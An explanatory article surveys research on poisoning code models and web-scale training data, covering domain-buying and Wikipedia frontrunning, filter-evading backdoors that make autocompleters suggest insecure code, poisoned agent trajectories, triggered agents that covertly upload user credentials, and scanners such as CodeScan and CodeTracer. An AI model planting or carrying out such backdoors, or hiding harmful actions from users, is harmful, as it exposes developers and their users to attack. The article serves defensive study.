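# Poisoning of code models and training data, and what it means for AI security tools

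## What is data poisoning, and can an outsider get poisoned data into a training set?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker has no access to the training software or the model itself. Code models, which are language models that write, complete, review or repair programs, are an obvious target because they learn largely from code that strangers have put on the internet. Companies also use these models to look for security flaws, and a model poisoned to mishandle one kind of flaw could write it into new programs or miss it in existing ones.

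In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a code model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it in a huge body of mostly public text and code. The resulting model can continue a program plausibly but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) observes that pretraining data comes from the open web, where anyone can post, while developers usually curate post-training data in private. Pretraining is therefore the natural stage for an outsider to target.

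Suppose a programmer has typed this much of a line of Python, which sets up encryption with the AES cipher:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_
```

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues used poisoned files to push code-completion models towards suggesting ECB, a weak encryption mode, instead of a sound one such as CBC. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks come out identical and patterns in the original show through. A model trained on such files has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Here the trigger is a line where the programmer picks an encryption mode, and the payload is the suggestion of ECB. Other backdoors respond to a rare string of characters or a certain kind of file path. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor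 as a learned conditional instruction to do a particular thing when the trigger appears. The model file need not contain any malicious program.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by model poisoning, or changing the model's weights directly, for instance by fine-tuning a model on bad examples and passing on the altered copy. This requires access to something used to train or distribute the model, such as a cloud server or an editor plug-in. A data poisoner has less power, but many more people can try it. As Schuster and colleagues point out, code completion models learn from thousands of repositories (online project folders), and every owner can change their own files.

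People often confuse data poisoning with prompt injection, which is an attack on a finished model. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while doing its job, such as a comment in a source file, and the model follows them. Removing the comment removes the effect, because the weights haven't changed. Poisoned data changes the weights during training, so the model carries the effect into every later conversation.

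### Buying expired domains

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset, and studied the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could change the dataset at all, and described two ways to do it, neither of which requires much money or skill.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a dataset's web addresses after the maintainer has listed them. Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, maintainers of many large datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, instead of the content itself. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the content from those addresses, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, some site owners let their domain names lapse. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can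 replace the original files, so anyone who downloads them later gets different content from what the maintainer saw. The attacker doesn't need to know when the download will happen.

In 2022 the team searched ten image datasets for expired domains that were on sale, and ranked the domains by how many images each dollar would buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the paper reports a share of 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, although its table gives slightly lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M for $1,000 on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

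The attack works only if someone downloads the data after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether people do, the team bought six domains from each dataset, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and logged who sent it. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also used a private copy of LAION-400M to test whether so few images could affect a model. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the altered copy. It misclassified six of the ten targets as intended.

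An old and simple fix is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that the downloading tool can discard any file that doesn't match. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang) released hashes. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But an image also fails the check if the site hosting it has only resized it. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason, and three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had none.

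### Editing just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is a harder target in one respect, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. A malicious edit made at a random time will rarely last long enough to end up in a dataset. But people who train on Wikipedia use its official snapshots, which are made twice a month and go through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady pace. An attacker can therefore use the time the last snapshot reached an article to get a good estimate of when the next one will. The attacker then edits the article shortly before that time, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

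The team estimated that an attacker making one attempt per article could get poisoned text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Among the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. For the English estimate, they combined two findings article by article. They could predict when an article's snapshot would be taken to within about an hour, conservatively, and 18 months of edit records showed that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

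The researchers calculated this from logs, without editing anything. They concede that blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker far below 6.5%. A more realistic attacker would pick a handful of articles and keep retrying, and for this the predictable timing matters more than the overall percentage.

They proposed that Wikipedia either snapshot its articles in random order or delay releasing each snapshot until trusted moderators' corrections have been applied. By their figures, allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

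### Publishing code, and commenting on other people's pages

None of this work involved code. The split-view prices are for image datasets, so they are a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a code dataset. An outsider can try to poison a code dataset more directly, by publishing a repository that a dataset builder might include.

The obstacle for an outsider is getting a poisoned project selected for the training set. When Schuster and colleagues were writing, builders of code datasets typically chose popular projects by their stars, the marks of approval that users give on GitHub. About 600 stars put a project among the top 5,000 in Python. Any user can star any project, so fake accounts can push one up the ranking, and online services offered stars for sale. Their argument that an attacker could get in this way is plausible, but they did not try to get a repository into anybody's dataset,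 and the argument depends on a selection rule from 2020. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly do not publish the rules they use now.

For ordinary web text the evidence is more recent and more direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that "almost anyone can create this content", and as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison every model the institute tested. Posting a document does not put it in a training set, though, because developers filter heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, set out to measure how much gets through when the attacker leaves comments under other people's web pages. They split the chance of success into three parts:

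*chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%*

In a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most open pretraining data, 3.4% had a comment section. Of the comments on those pages, 71.9% remained after the pages were converted to plain text. Of the resulting documents, 5.5% passed the form, language and quality filters used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

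At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Nearly all of those pages have nowhere to comment, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 posted comments by the same figures. The weak point in the estimate is the 3.4%, which counts pages where the researchers detected a comment system. They posted only to test sites on their own machines and simulated the rest, so the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators on real sites, which could cut the yield a good deal.

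The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route, since their content never reaches the extracted text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' test, this removed poison that relied on odd strings, but about two thirds of the planted false claims remained.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing comments that praised one brand over a rival. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean examples shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. They planted a general preference with no trigger, so the result does not show that comments can carry a backdoor. They also did not test code. One of the filters removes pages with too many symbols for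 their number of words, so comments full of code might well pass it less often than prose.

### Poisoning the records that agents learn from

For agents, post-training data is less private than it used to be. An agent is a model that uses tools to browse, edit files or run commands. To train one cheaply, developers run a stronger "teacher" agent on websites and tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a smaller model on the records. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested what happens when an attacker supplies some of those records. When 100 of about 4,000 records (2.5%) were poisoned, the trained agent leaked user data to the attacker in 97% of tasks where the trigger appeared, in a test that ran 115 tasks three times. With 40 poisoned records, it never leaked user data.

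They also tested an attacker who has no access to the records. This attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them, and the recording of its misbehaviour goes into the training set, so a prompt injection during data collection becomes data poisoning. Before fine-tuning on the poisoned records, the smaller model followed the same planted text in 17% of tasks on a tool-use benchmark and 41% on a web-browsing one. Afterwards it did so in 100% and 92%, so training accounted for most of the effect on the tool-use benchmark and about half on the web-browsing one.

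In these experiments, the researchers chose which pages and tools the teacher encountered. A real attacker would have to guess where a developer's agents will go, and nobody has measured how hard that is. Companies still take this route seriously. In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft's security teams in November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

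### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a deployed model by poisoning its training data. The closest claims involve jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 dropped its restrictions when a user told it to look up Pliny's work and "liberate" itself, even though it had no internet connection. They concluded that R1 had learned the trick from Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks on GitHub. They may be right, but they inferred this from the model's behaviour and produced no training records. A model trained on ordinary discussion of famous jailbreaks might respond the same way.

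*Training data poisoning*, a page by the security vendor Lakera, describes a similar case involving xAI's Grok 4. Typing "!Pliny" reportedly switched off the model's guardrails, and Lakera guesses that jailbreak posts in the training data were the "likely cause". A third episode involved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Some observers called it poisoning, but a threat researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* classed it as indirect prompt injection because the model had fetched the planted text through its search tool.

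Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of their domain-buying attack. They compared old and new copies of CC3M and LAION-400M for images that had changed after a domain got a new owner. The only match was a domain in CC3M whose new owner was serving advertisements.

Attackers do tamper with public code. In June 2026, someone used a contributor's account to add files to a Microsoft repository on GitHub, according to an analysis by the security company StepSecurity. The files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. The attack targeted those developers, and there is no sign that anyone meant to influence a model trained on the repository, though the same access would also have allowed that. The lack of confirmed poisoning cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and outsiders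 cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models.

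## Can poisoned data make a code model suggest insecure code?

Experiments by Schuster and colleagues showed that poisoned data can make a code model suggest insecure code. They used two autocompleters, tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The other was Pythia, an older kind of neural network that Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. It is unrelated to the later family of open models with the same name.

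The team trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories and chose three payloads that a busy programmer might accept. Besides ECB, they used SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an attacker in the middle steal web passwords, and a low iteration count in password-based encryption. Software turns a password into a key by running it through a scrambling function many times, which slows down each guess at the password. The minimum in the guidance the paper cites is 1,000 iterations, and a lower count makes guessing faster.

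ECB's repeated blocks can reveal information about the encrypted data. Suppose a hospital encrypts its patient records with AES, which works on 16-byte blocks, and one block of each record holds the diagnosis. Under ECB with a single key, all patients with the same diagnosis have the same encrypted block, so a thief who knows one patient's diagnosis can pick out everyone who shares it, even without the key. CBC mixes each block with the previous encrypted block and starts from a random value, so the repeats disappear.

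For the poison, the researchers collected lines of real code that choose an encryption mode, changed the mode to ECB, and inserted them into 800 ordinary files. They added another 800 files that used the encryption module normally, so that the model's other suggestions would stay sensible. The files had to be valid Python but didn't have to work, because nobody would run them. The team then trained a model on the ordinary repositories plus the poison for all three payloads, and tested it on about 1,500 files it had not seen. This table gives the share of tests in which the GPT-2 autocompleter's top suggestion was the insecure one:

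| Payload | Clean model | After data poisoning | After model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Too few iterations | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |

Only the data-poisoning column shows what an outsider could do. Data poisoning raised the model's average confidence in ECB from 7.8% to 88.2% without lowering its accuracy on other suggestions, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the attack. The last column shows model poisoning, in which the researchers fine-tuned a finished model directly on the poisoned files. The paper's most striking examples, in which confidence in ECB goes from under 4% to 100% inside a real project, also come from model poisoning.

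The clean GPT-2 model already listed ECB among its top five suggestions in every test, partly because the researchers' tool offered only options from the encryption module, so the attack only had to move ECB up a short list. But on Pythia, data poisoning never made ECB the top suggestion, although it did make SSLv3 the top suggestion in 39.5% of tests.

The researchers also tried to aim the attack at a single project. They gave the poisoned files some feature of the target, such as the name of a module that only that project uses, and added other files that lacked the feature and made the safe choice. For GPT-2 this took 3,000 files of each kind. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of tests in the targeted projects, but also in 22.0% of tests elsewhere. Model poisoning was far more precise, with rates of 73.6% in the targeted projects and 0.3% elsewhere. An outsider using data poisoning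 against one company would probably hit many others too, which makes discovery more likely.

An insecure suggestion does harm only if the programmer accepts it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 30 professional developers did three security-related tasks using a poisoned chat-style code generator, a poisoned autocompleter, or no tool. Those with the generator accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases. They wrote vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks, compared with 30% to 80% for those with the autocompleter. With 30 people split among three groups, the exact percentages mean little, but professionals clearly do accept poisoned code.

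### Early attempts at defence

Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that try to detect poisoned files from the traces they leave in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes code. They made the test easy by giving the defender some of the attacker's files to learn from. Depending on the model and payload, the methods still flagged between 17.8% and 89.8% of clean files, and they caught between 39% and 100% of poisoned ones. In the ECB attack on GPT-2, one method flagged 86% of the poisoned files and 81% of the clean ones, so a developer who removed every flagged file would have lost most of the dataset.

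Fine-pruning, which deletes the least active parts of the network and then retrains the model on data known to be clean, worked better. On the data-poisoned GPT-2 model, it cut ECB from 100% of top suggestions to none, and SSLv3 from 90.5% to 0.1%. On Pythia, it left SSLv3 at 7.3%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 percentage points for GPT-2 and 7 for Pythia, which the researchers considered significant for a completion tool. The defender also needs a clean and representative dataset, which may be hard to find if public code may be poisoned.

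### Hiding the payload from filters

A simpler defence is to filter the training data. The original attack leaves the insecure code visible in the poisoned files, so a developer can scan them with a static analyser, which checks code for known bad patterns without running it, and discard whatever it flags. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried this in *TROJANPUZZLE* with a publicly available rule and caught every poisoned file in their test.

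They then designed two attacks to get past the filter. The first, COVERT, moves the poisoned code into comments and documentation strings, which static analysers usually skip but a code model learns from like any other text. A defender could still find the payload by searching the whole file, so the second, TrojanPuzzle, leaves out the most suspicious part of the payload.

One of their tests used Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. Flask's `render_template` function neutralises any HTML that a visitor submits. The payload was a call to `jinja2.Template().render()`, which does not, so a visitor can plant a script that runs in other people's browsers. To hide the word "render", the attack replaces it with a random word, both in an import line near the top of the file and in the insecure call. Each poisoned file uses a different word, and from many such files the model learns to copy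 the word from the import line into the call. Real Flask programs almost always have "render" in that line (98% of the relevant files did), so the model fills it in and produces a complete insecure call that appeared nowhere in the poisoned data.

The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested four types of flaw on 40 prompts each, and counted an attack as successful if the payload appeared in any of the first ten suggestions. In the 350-million-parameter version, plain poisoning succeeded on 41.88% of prompts, COVERT on 41.25%, and TrojanPuzzle on 20.42%. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the rates were 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%. Moving the payload into comments, as COVERT does, therefore barely lowered the success rate, while leaving part of it out, as TrojanPuzzle does, roughly halved the rate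 at ten suggestions. All three attacks did slightly worse in a 2.7-billion-parameter version.

These rates somewhat overstate the attacks' effect. Programmers rarely look through ten suggestions, let alone 50, and the team reported the best result from three sampling settings. For path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder, the model produced the insecure code on 12.5% of prompts before poisoning. Longer training on the same data also weakened the attacks, which surprised the researchers. In the path-traversal test, TrojanPuzzle's success rate within ten suggestions fell from just over 50% after two passes through the data to 17.5% after ten passes.

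Fine-pruning was less effective here than on GPT-2. In the path-traversal test, after ten rounds of retraining on clean data, plain poisoning still succeeded on 55% of prompts and TrojanPuzzle on 25%, again within ten suggestions. When the researchers added ten poisoned files to the clean data, three rounds of retraining had no effect.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack that uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that the flaw remains but detectors no longer recognise it. The poisoned model learns to suggest this disguised code, so a check on the programmer's finished code can miss the flaw too.

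Newer models can detect flaws disguised in this way. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated 150 samples designed to fool GPT-4. When told which flaw to look for, GPT-4 recognised 22.67% of them and the newer GPT-5 mini recognised 98%. But attackers can use newer models too, and the same team used GPT-5 to write flawed code that GPT-5 missed.

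*Beware EviLLM* (2026), which proposes a rival attack through a hijacked browser or user account, calls poisoning "very vulnerable to data-cleansing". That is true of plain poisoning but too strong for the later attacks, which would require a developer to check comments as well as code, with a detector at least as good as the attacker's. The paper also objects that the attacker cannot change the model's behaviour once the data is in place. This is a drawback for anyone planting a particular flaw, since the library or function it depends on may have fallen out of use by the time programmers get the model.

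### Coding style as a trigger

GPT-2 and CodeGen are very small and old by 2026 standards. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. This is a model-poisoning attack, so it affects only developers who download the attacker's copy of the model. It shows what a backdoor in a fairly modern code model can do, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one through public data.

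The trigger is the layout of the programmer's existing code. Many teams use a formatter, a program that arranges spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules. The researchers found that 68% of the most popular Python repositories that accept outside contributions enforce a style. The attacker can tie the backdoor to the output of one formatter, which was Yapf in most of their experiments. The victim's own tools then add the trigger to every file, so the attacker doesn't have to insert a special phrase into anyone's prompt.

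The researchers fine-tuned the model in two stages, first to recognise styles in real code and then to write vulnerable code only when it saw one chosen style, the trigger. They built a separate model for each of five flaw types and allowed one suggestion per prompt. For improper input validation, where a program uses outside data without checking it, 90.9% of suggestions were vulnerable with the trigger and 5.8% without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%. Those prompts came from real programs in which the flaw could plausibly arise. On randomly chosen programs, the rate with the trigger was 46.8%. SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, was much harder to plant, at 35.3% with the trigger and 1.1% without.

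Asking the model to write secure code made almost no difference. Fine-tuning a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure programs did not remove the backdoor either. The rate for input validation stayed at about 98%, and the rate for SQL injection fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. Both tests used generated programs, and the attack works better on those than on real ones.

The attack has two weaknesses that a careful user could exploit. The altered models scored 73.8% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 85.4% for the original. The researchers also counted a suggestion as vulnerable only if CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, flagged it, so a team that already runs CodeQL with the same checks should get a warning about every suggestion counted in the attack's success rates.

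The best evidence here on data poisoning in newer models comes from Yan and colleagues, who tried the earlier attacks on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 by poisoning 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. The attacks still worked, though not always reliably. In a CodeLlama model poisoned with three versions of one payload, the plainest version appeared in the first suggestion for 3 of 20 prompts, and within five suggestions for 8. None of these studies poisoned the pretraining of a modern code model. Hu and colleagues did plant a backdoor during pretraining that remained after clean post-training, but its payload was one fixed command, which is probably easier for a model to learn than a general tendency to write subtly flawed code.

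### Scanning a model for insecure habits

Yan and colleagues repeated those attacks to test CodeScan, a scanner for people who can query a model but cannot see its weights or training data. CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete its payload once it has produced the first token, even when the trigger is absent.

The user picks a type of flaw and supplies some harmless programs, 20 in the experiments, each cut off just before the line where the flaw could occur. CodeScan adds the same candidate first token to each program, collects the model's continuations, and compares their structure, ignoring details such as variable names. If many have the same structure, a second language model judges whether the shared code contains the flaw. CodeScan repeats this with the next candidate token until it finds a payload or runs out of tokens or time.

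The paper reports accuracy above 97% across 117 models. Among those with about 7 billion parameters, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though it recovered the wrong payload for three, and wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean ones (7.41%). The team found no poisoning rate between about 0.2% and 5% that was low enough to escape the scan but high enough for the attack to work well. In the model with three versions of one payload, CodeScan found two and missed the third, which rarely appeared when triggered.

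CodeScan's main limitation is that the user must guess which flaws an attacker might have chosen. A clean result for cross-site scripting does not rule out weak encryption. CodeScan also looks for one piece of code that recurs, which suits the four attacks in the study. A style-triggered model that writes many different programs with the same type of flaw might not repeat any one piece of code, and the study did not test such a model.

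### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a system that starts from an insecure suggestion reported by a user. It uses a language model to describe the flaw in general terms. It then searches the fine-tuning data for the 500 examples most similar to the reported code, and uses the language model to check whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour.

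In tests on CodeGen with eight attacks and 80,000 clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples, while most of the ten rival methods missed more than half. After the examples it identified were removed, the attacks succeeded on at most 3% of prompts. Each investigation cost about $0.33. CodeTracer also remained effective when the attacker padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code or added comments to mislead the language model.

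CodeTracer's false-positive rate rounds to zero, but in one test about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, when only 20 files were poisoned. A developer loses nothing by deleting 40 harmless files, but anyone using the flags to find out who planted the flaw could accuse innocent people.

CodeTracer needs the full fine-tuning data, so it is a tool for whoever fine-tuned the model. It also assumes that the pretrained model was clean, so it could not trace a backdoor to poisoned web pages in the pretraining data. It depends on honest reports too. An attacker could report a made-up bad suggestion to get someone else's code removed, so the researchers recommend a human check. Above all, someone has to notice the insecure suggestion first, and most of the developers using the poisoned generator in Oh and colleagues' experiment did not.

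## How much poisoned data does a backdoor need, and does it survive later training?

Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of their fine-tuning files, and Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% to 5%. An outsider would struggle to reach shares like these in pretraining. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, and poisoning even 0.1% of them would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, models become harder to poison as their training sets grow. If it needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives no protection, and an attacker has more places to plant those documents.

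*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested which is true. The team, mostly from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup with three random seeds.

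Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tested the backdoor by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

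For the largest model, the poisoned share was tiny:

*250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens*

*420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%*

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model. The share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked equally well. One likely reason, raised in the paper, is that larger models learn more from each example. Another is probably that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean data does little to teach the model a different response.

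The team then tried a second payload, meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models, starting from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

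Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted a curve to the results, in which *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones:

*attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)*

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could also fit their data, so the small size of this increase matters more than the exact numbers.

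The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the developer trains the model, including the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each update. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate. An outside attacker cannot choose or find out the learning rate.

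The 250-document figure comes from one payload, gibberish output, in models of up to 13 billion parameters that had gone through no post-training, so it does not show that 250 documents can make any model do anything. Gibberish is easy to learn because any nonsense will do, and most attackers would have little use for it. Souly and colleagues say they explored only "a narrow subset of backdoors", and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they had not shown a backdoor surviving realistic post-training.

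### A harmful command needs far more

Hu and colleagues tested a payload that a real attacker might want, and put their models through full post-training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing shell commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same memorised command could do different things to different victims.

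The experiments used two triggers. The everyday trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in the normal work of someone at Anthropic. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page.

A language model wrote the 500,000 poisoned documents, which covered 20 subject areas with 500 topics each, and each topic in 50 styles. They made up 0.1% of the training tokens. In the more effective design, each document stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. The other design showed sample conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command. With the everyday trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on the statements produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts,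 compared with 3.2% for the one trained on the conversations. The researchers suspect that clean post-training overwrites a copied response more easily than a learned claim about what a situation requires.

Allowing 32 tries raises these figures considerably. On a single try, the everyday trigger worked 50.9% of the time. The rare trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries, but only 1.8% of the time on a single try. If all prompts had been equally susceptible, a 1.8% chance per try would have produced at least one hit on about 44% of them, so the hits must have been concentrated on a few prompts. Measuring success within 32 tries is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it overstates the risk from an attacker who gets one chance.

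The team also tried smaller doses. This table shows how often the rare trigger worked within 32 tries, after all post-training:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The bottom row averages three runs per model, and every other figure comes from a single run. In the smaller-dose runs, the two smaller models also trained on less clean text, 15 billion and 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With the everyday trigger, 250 documents produced no hits at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 produced none in the two smaller models, the only ones tested at that dose.

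These results do not show that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and the backdoor worked more often in the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 documents than it did on average at that size with 500,000. The experiment had too few runs and too much variation to rule out a constant number, but it does show that 250 documents of this kind were not enough for this payload.

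Comparing the number of poisoned documents with Souly and colleagues' is a little unfair to Hu and colleagues, whose documents averaged only about 200 tokens. Their 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Even so, Souly and colleagues' backdoor reliably produced gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' produced the harmful command on 14 prompts in 1,000.

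The larger doses would also be much harder to deliver. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to place 250 documents, and more than 12 million to place 500,000.

### Number and share in other experiments

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies how many fine-tuning examples it takes to plant a harmful action in an agent. The agent behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026. It then does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes and publishes a model, which is model poisoning, but the number of examples needed is also relevant to an attacker who can only add examples to another developer's fine-tuning data.

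Researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests, with one try each. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. The percentage of poisoned data was a poor predictor of success, with backdoors installed in 22 of 48 runs at 25% to 35% but only 6 of 17 at 35% to 45%.

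Success also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The clean examples also taught the model when not to act. Among backdoors that worked, 31 of 36 almost never activated without the trigger when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The researchers conclude that a bigger clean dataset offers no protection, but they varied its size only fourfold. Their evidence is much weaker than that of Souly and colleagues, who tested a hundredfold range.

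*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 poisoned samples among 454,451 were enough to implant a backdoor in a code model. The models tested were small and wrote one-sentence descriptions of Java functions. The trigger was an extra line of code or a comment that did nothing, and the payload was a fixed, false description. A model like this could mislead a reviewer who relies on its descriptions.

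The detailed results are weaker than that claim. On the full dataset, success rates ranged from 0% to 14.1%, depending on the model and the type of trigger. The simplest trigger, a fixed line of code, worked 2.16% of the time in one model and 2.94% in the other. With the same 20 poisoned samples in datasets of up to 300,000, it had worked more than 60% of the time in both. So extra clean data did dilute the poison here, but the poisoned share alone can't explain the results either. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack failed with one poisoned sample in a dataset of 10,000 but worked with 20 in a dataset of 200,000.

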